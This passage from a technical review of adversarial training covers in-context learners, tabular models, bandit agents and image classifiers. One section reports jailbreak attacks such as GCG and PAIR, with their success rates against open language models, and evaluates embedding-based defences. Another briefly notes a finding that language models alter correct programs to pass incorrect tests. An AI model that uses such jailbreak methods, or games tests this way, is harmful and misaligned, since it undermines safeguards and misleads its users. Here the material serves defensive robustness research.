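| Equal | $1 + 50 \times 0.1 = 6$ | $51 \times 0.15 = 7.65$ | −1.65 |
| By strength | $1 + 50 \times 0.1^2 = 1.5$ | $(1 + 50 \times 0.1) \times 0.15 = 0.9$ | 0.6 |

A negative score means a wrong answer. More generally, suppose the strong features have size $\alpha$, the weak ones have size $\beta$, and the attack budget is close to $\beta$. Ignoring constant factors, the attack defeats a model that weights all features equally once there are $\alpha/\beta$ weak features for every strong one. If the model instead weights features by their strength, the attack needs $(\alpha/\beta)^2$ weak features for every strong one. For sizes of 160/255 and 8/255, these ratios are 20 and 400.

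If the budget is too large, the best one-layer linear transformer outputs zero for every query. With very many weak features, this happens even when the budget is close to the size of those features. A simple rule that uses only the query's largest value would still work in these tasks at any budget below 0.5, so the limitation comes from the model.

Weighting features by strength can also reduce clean accuracy. If the strong feature occasionally points to the wrong class, the robust model tends to misclassify those inputs, while a model with equal weights may classify them correctly using the weak features.

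### Approaching the best possible error

In October 2026, Kumano extended the theory to several layers and to features of any strength. Each task has two classes of normally distributed inputs. The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ are the same in every task except for a random rotation. The rotation changes which directions are informative, so the model has to find them from the examples. The attacker can move the query by a Euclidean distance $\rho$.

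The target is the lowest error under attack that any classifier could achieve, even one that knew the task exactly. After adversarial training on $T$ tasks, with $N$ clean examples per prompt, the transformer's error on an unseen task exceeds this minimum by at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

with high probability. A hundred times as many training tasks reduce the first term to a tenth, and ten times as many examples do the same for the second. Increasing only one of them leaves the other term in place.

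Even with unlimited tasks and examples, ordinary training leaves a fixed gap between the model and the best robust classifier under attack, unless all the informative directions have the same variance. In that case, the best clean and robust classifiers are the same. Clean examples in the prompt reveal the classes but not how strong an attacker will be, so the model has to learn during its earlier training how much to allow for an attack.

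Depth matters because of how a linear transformer builds the best robust weights, $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$, the formula from the earlier two-feature example. The model doesn't compute the inverse directly. The examples provide an estimate of $\mu$, and each further layer can multiply by their average $xx^\top$, which contains $\Sigma$. With $L$ layers, the weights can combine

$$\mu,\ \Sigma\mu,\ \ldots,\ \Sigma^{L-1}\mu .$$

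If the informative directions have $r$ different variances, a combination of $r$ such terms gives the best weights exactly. In the two-feature example, $r = 2$ and the best robust weights are $0.98\mu - 0.48\Sigma\mu$. A model with too few layers to produce the best weights can still come close to the optimal error. In this example, a single layer can produce only multiples of $\mu$, but its error under attack would be 31.1%, compared with the optimal 30.8%. In Kumano's simulations with $r = 10$, two layers were nearly optimal.

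The guarantee for adversarial training relies on several assumptions:

- Inputs are normally distributed within each class, and all tasks share the same mean and covariance up to rotation. The mean is not zero, and every direction has some variance.
- The examples are clean, and $\rho$ is smaller than the length of $\mu$.
- The transformer uses linear attention and has at least $r$ layers.
- The loss is a smooth function such as the logistic loss, and training finds its global minimum among weights of limited size.

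The last assumption is strong. Kumano proves that gradient-based training reaches the optimum only for a two-layer model with $r \le 2$, where training changes a single matrix. The constants left out of the error bound may also depend on the depth and the number of input values, so we can't tell from the theorem how many tasks a practical model would need.

Simulations with ten-layer models and 1,000 training tasks show the difference between the two kinds of training. The inputs have 100 values, and $\rho = 0.8$. The output is linear in the query, so Kumano could calculate the worst perturbation exactly, which rules out gradient masking. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

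| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |

With more examples, the ordinary model became more accurate on clean queries but, on average, easier to attack. Its accuracy under attack varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points or more in the last two rows. A plausible reason for the decline under attack is that better estimates let the model rely more on features that help on clean queries but are easy for an attacker to manipulate.

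### Tests on real images

Both studies also tested classification of images from two classes at a time. The one-layer models are linear transformers from Kumano and colleagues. The six-layer models, from Kumano, use ordinary softmax attention and were tested on classes absent from their training data. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Images | Layers | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
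|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 1 | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6 | 77.4% / 27.6% | 67.0% / 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs of objects) | 6 | 78.0% / 23.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

For the one-layer models, the $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets. For the six-layer models, Kumano reduced each image to 512 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training images vary most. The prompt contained 50 clean examples of each class. The attacker could change the query's 512 numbers by a Euclidean distance of up to $0.1\sqrt{512}$, or about 2.26. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 64 × 64-pixel colour image, would alter each value by about 5/255.

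Adversarial training raises accuracy under attack on all five datasets, but a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 50% with or without an attack. The adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack is barely above 50% on Tiny ImageNet and below it on CIFAR-10. The results on MNIST and Caltech-256 are much stronger evidence that the model learns useful robust features from its prompt.

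Kumano tested the six-layer models with APGD-CE and a version of FAB, each for 100 steps. Both attacks use gradients, so gradient masking could still inflate the scores. Kumano left out Square Attack because it depends on pixel layout, which the 512 numbers do not preserve.

An attacker could also spread one budget across the examples and the query. He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, use this threat model to study the gap between a transformer's error on its training prompts and its error on new ones. They find that learned positional encoding, which gives the model information about the order of the examples, widens this gap, and widens it more under attack. Order carries no information in their regression tasks, so the encoding's extra parameters make overfitting easier without helping the model solve the tasks.

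### Models for tables

Tabular foundation models are a practical use of in-context learning. They train on many synthetic tables and classify a new row using labelled rows in the prompt. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, by altering the row to classify while leaving the labelled rows unchanged.

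The attack, CAA, first follows gradients and then runs a genetic search. It can move an input by a distance of at most 0.5 and must keep the data plausible, so it can't, for example, make a salary negative. The table compares the two models with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and STG, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. The scores are the share of rows from the positive class that each model classifies correctly, first without the attack and then with it.

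| Model | Credit decisions | Phishing links | Intensive-care survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% / 9.0% | 97.1% / 25.2% | 70.7% / 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% / 10.2% | 96.7% / 20.2% | 75.5% / 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% / 10.3% | 97.4% / 16.3% | 80.4% / 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% / 52.6% | 93.3% / 56.9% | 77.6% / 63.6% |

The foundation models are about as fragile as XGBoost and much more fragile than STG. A test with gradients alone would have missed much of this weakness. On phishing links, the gradient stage left TabICL at 82.9%, but the full attack lowered it to 20.2%. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. On the credit data, rows altered to attack VIME, another neural network, reduced TabICL to 8.8%.

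Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. One fine-tunes the weights on attacked rows, like ordinary adversarial training. The other keeps the weights fixed and changes only the labelled rows in the prompt:

1. Split the labelled rows into several parts and set one part aside.
2. Use the other parts as the prompt and attack the rows set aside, with a budget of 0.3.
3. Put the altered rows back with their original labels, then repeat with the next part.

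The process runs for several rounds. Each attack starts from the clean version of a row, so the row's total change never exceeds the budget. The finished prompt shows the model that a row can move towards the other class and still keep its label. Kumano's approach does the reverse, putting the robustness in the weights and leaving the examples clean.

On the credit data, changing the prompt raised the score under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, and it worked better than fine-tuning the weights. An adversarially trained STG scored 81.5%. These figures count only the positive class, so a model that classified every row as positive would score 100%. The adversarially trained STG scores higher under attack than the ordinary STG does when it isn't attacked, which suggests that its training made it classify more rows as positive. A similar shift could explain part of the gain from changing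 the prompt.

### Language models trained on perturbed embeddings

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give harmful answers it was trained to refuse. Developers can train a model on jailbreaks, but finding them is slow because text consists of separate tokens, which an attack can't change slightly as it can pixels. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids this search by perturbing the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts tokens. Embeddings can be changed slightly, so CAT can use projected gradient descent (PGD).

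The perturbed embeddings need not correspond to any real text, so it isn't obvious why this training should protect against written jailbreaks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study this using a linear transformer that solves regression tasks from examples. During training, the attacker moves the embedding of each example's input by up to $\epsilon$. During testing, the attacker changes the original inputs of the last $M$ of $N$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, as a stand-in for a harmful string added to the end of a prompt. The theory doesn't cover altered queries.

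Fu and Wang replace the training loss with a simpler upper bound and solve that problem exactly. Up to constant factors, the trained model's error under attack is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\right)\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} + \text{constant},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. For a given embedding matrix, a larger $\epsilon$ in training lowers this limit, which is their explanation of why CAT works.

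The exact solution also shows a possible cost. If inputs are single numbers with variance 1, the embedding multiplies them by $s$, and the prompt is long, training scales the model's predictions by about

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \epsilon^2}.$$

With $s = \epsilon = 1$, a false example has half its usual influence, but predictions from clean prompts also shrink to half their correct size. As $\epsilon$ grows, the model approaches one that always answers zero, which is useless even though no attacker can hijack it. The bound on the error can therefore fall without the model predicting better under attack. Training also determines $s$, and a larger $s$ could offset a larger $\epsilon$.

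The formula is a reason to keep the singular values similar, since large ones raise the numerator and a very small minimum lowers the denominator. Fu and Wang add the variance of these values to the CAT loss as a penalty to get ER-CAT. They tested it on six open language models with 100 harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the success rate of GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. It also shows how often a judge preferred each model's ordinary answers to those of an older reference model.

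| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Preferred answers: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
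| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Both methods make GCG much less successful, but they make ordinary answers much worse. They also protect against PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. On Vicuna-7B, for example, PAIR's success rate fell from 64.4% to 7.8% with CAT and 16.0% with ER-CAT. This is good evidence that training on perturbed embeddings can protect against written attacks.

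The evidence for the new penalty is weaker. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT gives Vicuna-7B much better answers with a modest loss of protection, and gives Llama-2-7B more protection with little loss of answer quality. But on Llama-3.1-8B, it lowers the share of preferred answers by 16 percentage points. GCG's success rate on that model falls by only one point, and the success rate of BEAST, a similar attack, rises from 4.4% to 9.0%.

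The weight on resisting attacks also differed, at 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, which could itself explain ER-CAT's better ordinary answers and weaker protection. Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty on the singular values from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models and found no clear trend in either score. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same weight of 0.1, so that they differed only in this penalty.

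## Can a model be trained to learn from corrupted rewards?

When an in-context learner makes decisions, its past rewards become part of its prompt, so a false reward can affect every later choice. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained a transformer to handle false rewards. In simple bandit problems, it loses far less reward under attack than standard algorithms, partly because it learns about the tasks and the attacks in advance.

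### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Their method builds on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. DPT reads a history of states, actions and rewards and predicts the best next action. The simplest tasks are bandits with no context, whose actions are called arms. Training is ordinary supervised learning:

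1. Draw a random task, such as a five-armed bandit with new average rewards.
2. Generate a history in that task, for instance by choosing arms at random.
3. Label the history with the task's best action, which the designers know because they created the task.
4. Train the transformer to predict this label from the first step of the history, the first two steps, and so on.

The loss is

$$-\sum_{j} \log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D_j),$$

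where $D_j$ is the first $j$ steps of the history, $s$ is the current state, $a^*$ is the best action, and $M_\theta$ is the probability the transformer gives it.

In a new task, the history starts empty and the weights stay fixed. At each step, the transformer draws an action from its predicted probabilities and adds the result to the history. It explores without being trained to explore. If the history leaves a 30% chance that arm 2 is best, the loss is lowest when the model gives arm 2 that same probability, so it still tries the arm fairly often.

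Thompson sampling follows the same rule, choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to Thompson sampling if the transformer fits its training distribution exactly and the histories were generated without privileged information about the task. On five-armed bandits, DPT performed as well as Thompson sampling and UCB, the context-free counterpart of LinUCB.

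### How false rewards mislead it

DPT learns these probabilities from uncorrupted histories. Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.9 and arm B gives 0.7, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. An attacker subtracts 1 from A's reward in 40% of the steps that use it, which lowers A's average to 0.5 and makes B look better.

Discarding the highest 40% and lowest 40% of A's rewards raises the estimate only to about 0.60. If the attacker subtracts 2 instead, the plain average falls to 0.1 and the trimmed average to 0.57. Trimming therefore limits the damage but still leaves the arms in the wrong order.

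The data still contain the information needed to rank them correctly, because 60% of A's rewards cluster around 0.9. A learner that expects noise of 0.3 and a minority of false rewards could recognise the two clusters and ignore the smaller one. A transformer trained on corrupted histories could learn a similar rule, though nobody has shown that it uses this one.

### Training with one attacker per task

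AT-DPT, the adversarially trained version, starts from a pretrained DPT. In the bandit experiments, the extra training works as follows:

1. Draw 200 tasks and give each its own attacker.
2. Let the transformer play 500 steps in every task. At each step, the attacker falsifies the reward with probability $\varepsilon$, which is 0.4 in the main tests. The transformer's history contains the rewards it observed, while the attacker sees the true ones.
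3. Update each attacker with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, to lower the true reward that the transformer collects.
4. Update the transformer on the corrupted histories to predict the action that is truly best.
5. Repeat for 20 rounds.

Leaving out a similar penalty on the variance of the false rewards, each attacker maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \bar r_h\Big] - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \lVert \mu_\phi - \mu \rVert_2 - B\big).$$

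Here $\bar r_h$ is the true reward at step $h$, $\mu$ and $\mu_\phi$ list the true and falsified average rewards of all the arms, and $B$ is the budget. With $B = 3$, the attacker can shift one arm by 3 or each of the five by 1.34. These are large shifts, since the true averages lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can exceed the budget but incurs a penalty. With $\lambda = 10$, exceeding it by 0.1 incurs a penalty of 1 point, which is worthwhile if it lowers the transformer's reward by more than 1 point.

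The test attackers come from a different training run, so the transformer was not trained against them. The extra stage takes only about 0.4 hours on one graphics processor, after 3.4 hours of pretraining.

### Results on five-armed bandits

Choosing arms at random for 500 steps would result in a regret of about 167, because the best of five arms gives a reward of 0.83 on average and a random arm gives 0.5. The table shows each method's regret both when an attacker trained against that method corrupts 40% of steps and when there is no attack.

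| Method | Under attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| DPT without adversarial training | 59.4 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, tuned | 92.5 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB, tuned | 82.5 | 15.8 |

The robust UCB trims extreme rewards, as in the example above. The other robust baseline uses an idea described in *Corruption Robust Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits*. Nobody can compute the correct probabilities from corrupted rewards alone, so this method replaces them with substitutes that are harder to manipulate.

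AT-DPT's regret roughly doubles under attack, while Thompson sampling's grows elevenfold. Without an attack, AT-DPT's regret is 1.5 points higher than DPT's and 4.3 points higher than Thompson sampling's.

Its advantage is smaller when the attacker corrupts fewer steps. In this comparison, every method faces the same attackers, which Sasnauskas and colleagues trained against Thompson sampling:

| Steps corrupted | AT-DPT | DPT | Thompson sampling | Robust UCB |
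|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2 | 21.9 | 27.4 | 19.6 |
| 20% | 19.4 | 35.1 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| 40% | 29.8 | 61.6 | 94.3 | 79.9 |

AT-DPT does worse when the shifts are random instead of chosen to do harm. With 40% of steps corrupted, its regret was 37.7, compared with 34.4 for Thompson sampling and 31.8 for robust UCB. The difference from Thompson sampling is about as large as the uncertainty in either figure, but the first version of the paper reported a much wider gap, 45.4 against 19.1. Training on random shifts doesn't solve the problem. At 20% corruption, a model trained that way had a regret of 21.0 under random shifts, compared with 20.4 for AT-DPT and 18.7 for Thompson sampling.

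### Attackers that adapt

The attackers so far follow a fixed rule for each arm. An adaptive attacker is itself a transformer that reads the history of actions and true rewards before choosing each false reward, so it can change its behaviour as the learner settles on an arm. These are the regrets under both kinds of attacker, each trained against AT-DPT:

| Method | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker | No attack |
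|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained on fixed attackers | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
| AT-DPT, trained on adaptive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 90.2 | 9.1 |
| Robust UCB, tuned | 88.4 | 85.1 | 15.8 |

A model trained only on fixed attackers does no better than robust UCB against an adaptive attacker. Training on adaptive attackers restores most of the protection but increases regret in the other two columns. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest training on both kinds of attacker but have not tried it.

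The learned attackers are also weaker than they could be. Thompson sampling had a regret of 94 against its own attacker at a budget of 3, but only 65 at a budget of 5. As with image classifiers, less harm at a larger budget is a sign of a poor search, so the attacker with a budget of 5 had not found the best attack after 20 rounds. AT-DPT's regret could therefore be higher under a stronger attacker than in these tests.

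### Linear bandits, grids and images

In the linear bandit tests, each of the ten arms has two features, and a hidden rule that differs between tasks turns them into the arm's average reward. With 40% of steps corrupted and an attacker trained against each method, AT-DPT had a regret of 2.5, compared with 71.4 for DPT, 35.2 for LinUCB and 35.4 for the tuned version of Ding and colleagues' wider-bonus method. Without an attack, all four had regrets between 2.9 and 3.9.

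The task's design may explain part of this large gap. The arms' features are the same in every task, and with a linear rule, the best arm must lie at a corner of the polygon that encloses all ten arms. A pretrained model can therefore learn which arms are never best, and an attacker gains little by making those look good.

The other tests involve movement. In Darkroom2, an agent searches a 5 × 5 grid for two hidden goals, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2. In Miniworld, it must use camera images to find the correct one of four coloured boxes. The table shows total true reward, so higher is better, again with 40% of steps corrupted.

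| Task | Method | Under attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkroom2 | AT-DPT | 242 | 267 |
| | DPT | 144 | 307 |
| | Natural policy gradient | 229 | 242 |
| | Q-learning | 225 | 226 |
| Miniworld | AT-DPT | 105 | 113 |
| | DPT | 70 | 110 |
| | PPO | 84 | 124 |

The three conventional algorithms were first trained for 100 episodes on each task, while the transformers had to infer the task within the episode. AT-DPT's lead over natural policy gradient in Darkroom2 is small, so its main advantage there is speed. It also earns 40 points less than DPT when rewards are not corrupted. In Miniworld, AT-DPT's score under attack has an uncertainty of 16 points, and PPO faced attackers trained against DPT and AT-DPT rather than against PPO, so PPO's score may be too high.

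In one Darkroom2 attack, DPT, a transformer, failed in a way that an averaging algorithm would not. The attacker raised the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3. DPT's pretraining data contained no rewards of 3, and it went to a low-reward square and stayed there. After the next round of training, the same attack no longer worked.

### Is the comparison fair?

AT-DPT is trained on many tasks from the same distribution as the test tasks, with attackers that corrupt the same share of steps as in testing. UCB starts each bandit problem without any such training, but its guarantees hold regardless of which distribution the problem comes from. AT-DPT has no guarantee and might fail on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

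The classical methods do get some help. Robust UCB is given the true fraction of corrupted steps. Thompson sampling needs a prior, a starting belief about average rewards, which Lee and colleagues set to match the true mean and variance in their own tests. Sasnauskas and colleagues do not state their prior. They also tuned the robust baselines because the recommended settings did badly. For example, robust Thompson sampling takes an estimate of the total corruption as input. The actual total was about 120, but the method worked best with a setting of 0.5, which leaves it little protection and makes it behave much like ordinary Thompson sampling.

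The poor results at the recommended settings are unsurprising, because worst-case methods keep exploring until the possible corruption no longer matters, and a total corruption of 120 is too large for that to happen within 500 steps. These tests therefore provide little evidence about how the same methods would do over a million rounds with light corruption.

Comparing AT-DPT with DPT avoids most of these problems, since both were pretrained on the task distribution and only AT-DPT was trained against attackers. AT-DPT had a regret of 24 and DPT had 59, which is good evidence that the adversarial stage itself helps. Another transformer was trained to imitate Thompson sampling instead of predicting the best arm. Under the attacker aimed at DPT, it had a regret of 84.5, compared with 97.8 for Thompson sampling and 24.1 for AT-DPT, so pretraining on the tasks is not enough by itself.

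The study doesn't include a Thompson sampler that accounts for the attacker in its model of the rewards, which would be a stronger baseline. Sasnauskas and colleagues consider the use of prior knowledge a strength of their approach because it lets a designer build an algorithm suited to the expected tasks.

### When the oracle makes mistakes

Sasnauskas and colleagues see the need for an oracle, a source of correct best actions, as the main limitation. An oracle is readily available in a simulation. For real tasks, Lee and colleagues suggest taking the actions from another trained agent, and in a grid task DPT did about as well with actions from PPO as with the oracle's. Sasnauskas and colleagues warn that such an agent may not be available when an attacker is present, and propose using recorded histories with simulated attacks instead.

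They also tested AT-DPT with demonstrations that were sometimes suboptimal. The bandit columns give regret under the attacker aimed at Thompson sampling, and the last column gives reward in Darkroom2 under AT-DPT's own attacker.

| Suboptimal demonstrations | Bandit, 10% corrupted | Bandit, 20% corrupted | Darkroom2, 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 19.0 | 242 |
| 10% | 21.0 | 25.9 | 225 |
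| 20% | 26.0 | 31.2 | 199 |
| 30% | 32.0 | 36.8 | 179 |

When 10% of steps are corrupted, AT-DPT loses nearly all of its advantage over DPT, whose regret is about 22, if 10% of the demonstrations are suboptimal. When 20% of steps are corrupted, the advantage lasts until about 30% of the demonstrations are suboptimal. A likely cause is that the transformer learns to reproduce the demonstrators' mistakes, since it draws its actions from the probabilities it predicts.

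Mukherjee, Hanna and colleagues (2024) train a transformer for bandits without giving it the best action. Their approach could remove the need for an oracle if it also works with corrupted rewards.

### Language models that read rewards

General language models appear to use rewards differently from DPT, a small transformer trained for one family of tasks. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six small and mid-sized language models their earlier attempts at a task together with the scores. On coding problems and a text-based science game, one model improved over repeated attempts even with reversed, random or no scores. When all six were given fixed sets of earlier attempts at coding problems, true scores led to better results than both reversed and random scores in only 14 of 360 model-problem pairs.

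False scores do little damage to such a model because it largely ignores scores, so it isn't robust in the way AT-DPT is. More detailed feedback can still mislead it. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even recent language models change correct programs to satisfy incorrect test cases, and that training on perturbed feedback removes only some of this behaviour.

Learning from corrupted rewards is harder when the environment changes, because a sudden fall in an action's reward may be genuine. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) lists poisoned histories among the open problems for such environments. AT-DPT's tasks stay the same throughout an episode, so it never has to distinguish an attack from a real change in reward.

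## Does robustness to the attack used in training extend to other attacks?

In most tests against attacks not used in training, protection extends to attacks similar to the training attack but drops quickly for less similar ones. AT-DPT lost most of its advantage against adaptive attackers when it was trained only on fixed ones. Every defence runs this risk because an attacker can choose a different attack after the developer has chosen the one used in training.

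### Classifiers trained for one norm

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained two WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD, one for a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and the other for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They tested both networks with twelve attacks. StAdv distorts an image by displacing its pixels slightly, ReColor shifts its colours, and Snow adds artificial snowflakes. The table gives accuracy in percent under some of the twelve attacks.

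| Attack | Trained on $\ell_2$ | Trained on $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 85.5 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 70.0 | 59.4 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 29.4 | 51.0 |
| ReColor | 33.7 | 56.3 |
| Snow | 24.6 | 36.8 |
| StAdv | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Worst of all twelve | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks protects against $\ell_2$ attacks better than the reverse, and the sizes of the two budgets may explain why. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, alters each value by only 2.3/255, well within the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. But a change that uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget can have an $\ell_2$ norm about 3.5 times the budget used in $\ell_2$ training. StAdv falls outside both budgets, because moving a sharp edge even slightly can change the values beside it a lot.

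The last row counts an image as correct only if the network withstands every attack on it. Both networks score far below the 10% that random guessing would get. Talluri notes the same result in MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths.

### Adding attacks as they appear

A developer can fine-tune the network whenever a new attack appears, but the network then forgets the old one. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an $\ell_2$-trained network on StAdv alone, its accuracy under the Euclidean attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. To limit this, they add a penalty called adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation (ALR) to both the first training and the fine-tuning:

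$$\lambda \max_{x' \in C(x)} \lVert z(x') - z(x) \rVert_2 .$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of logits for image $x$, and $C(x)$ contains the images the current training attack allows. The penalty works like the stability term in TRADES, but uses a plain distance between logits instead of the KL divergence.

Their theory shows that, apart from a sampling error, the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the logits. Training on one attack directly shrinks only that attack's distance, so the theorem gives no guarantee against an unseen attack. In practice, the other attack's distance seems to shrink too. With $\lambda = 1$ in the first training, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 48.2% under StAdv and from 44.9% to 65.5% under ReColor. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points and training time doubled. The StAdv and ReColor tests used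 20 optimisation steps and no gradient-free attack, so gradient masking could account for some of the gain.

The next table shows the networks' results after Dai and colleagues introduced $\ell_2$, StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ and ReColor attacks, in that order. Times are totals over all stages.

| Training | Clean | Average of four attacks | Worst of four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the newest attack | 90.4% | 42.3% | 2.5% | 16.1 |
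| The same with ALR | 90.5% | 46.0% | 19.2% | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on a mix of known attacks | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| The same with ALR | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the worst known attack for each image | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |

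Continuing to train on old attacks matters more than the ALR penalty. Fine-tuning on the worst known attack without ALR takes as long as fine-tuning on the mix with ALR and does slightly better in the worst case, but it lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. The stronger argument for ALR is that it gives some robustness to new attacks before the model trains on them. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all the known attacks beat fine-tuning.

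Random noise can replace the adversarial search in the penalty. For the $\ell_\infty$ network, this raised accuracy under StAdv from 6.3% to 42.3% but lowered accuracy under the attack used in training from 51.0% to 40.6%. During fine-tuning, noise often reduced worst-case performance.

### FGSM against PGD in a power network

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, ran a small cross-test of agents on a simulated power network with 123 nodes. An agent sets the network's inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour. The attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal voltage. A violation occurs when a true voltage is more than 5% above or below nominal. The table gives the average reward per day, with total violations over 50 simulated days in brackets.

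| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.1 | −23.3 (3,000) | −20.0 (5,437) |
| FGSM | −6.9 | −9.4 (0) | −10.4 (257) |
| PGD | −6.7 | −9.2 (0) | −8.5 (0) |

Training an agent against either attack also protects it against the other, but only the PGD-trained agent avoids violations under both. The FGSM-trained agent didn't collapse under PGD, although FGSM-trained classifiers sometimes do.

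This is about the easiest test of whether robustness extends to another attack, because both attacks follow the same gradient, alter the same readings and have the same budget, and neither plans ahead. Chung and Zhang trained only one agent per method, so a gap like −9.2 against −9.4 is little evidence of a real difference. The ordinary agent may also be a weak baseline, because it learned more slowly than the other two and had 650 violations with no attack.

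### Redrawing what the agent sees

PGD adds noise to a picture but usually leaves its content unchanged. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, an attack that replaces the picture with a new one. A diffusion model trained on ordinary play generates a plausible next frame from the last four steps. At each denoising step, the attack steers the frame towards one that would make the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state. An autoencoder trained on ordinary frames helps keep the result realistic.

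One version, SHIFT-O, starts from the true history. In a driving simulator, it erased the pedestrians from a crossing. SHIFT-I instead continues from its own false history, so the car seems to have already passed the crossing. The table gives returns under SHIFT-O first and SHIFT-I second, with every frame attacked.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | AirSim (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
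| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-Reg | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-RL | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

SA-Reg and WocaR-RL agents won at Pong under PGD in Liang and colleagues' tests, but here they lose almost every point. In Freeway they still do much better than an ordinary agent. In AirSim they do worse than an ordinary agent, but their returns may have been lower even without an attack, which the comparison doesn't report.

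Training is not the only cause of these failures. If the picture contains no pedestrian, a policy that sees only the picture has no reason to brake. A defence needs some other source of information, such as memory. DMBP uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true frame from earlier ones. When SHIFT-O redrew only a quarter of the frames, DMBP kept a score of 31.0 in Freeway but still lost in Pong, with a score of −9.8.

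### Can robust training make an agent weaker?

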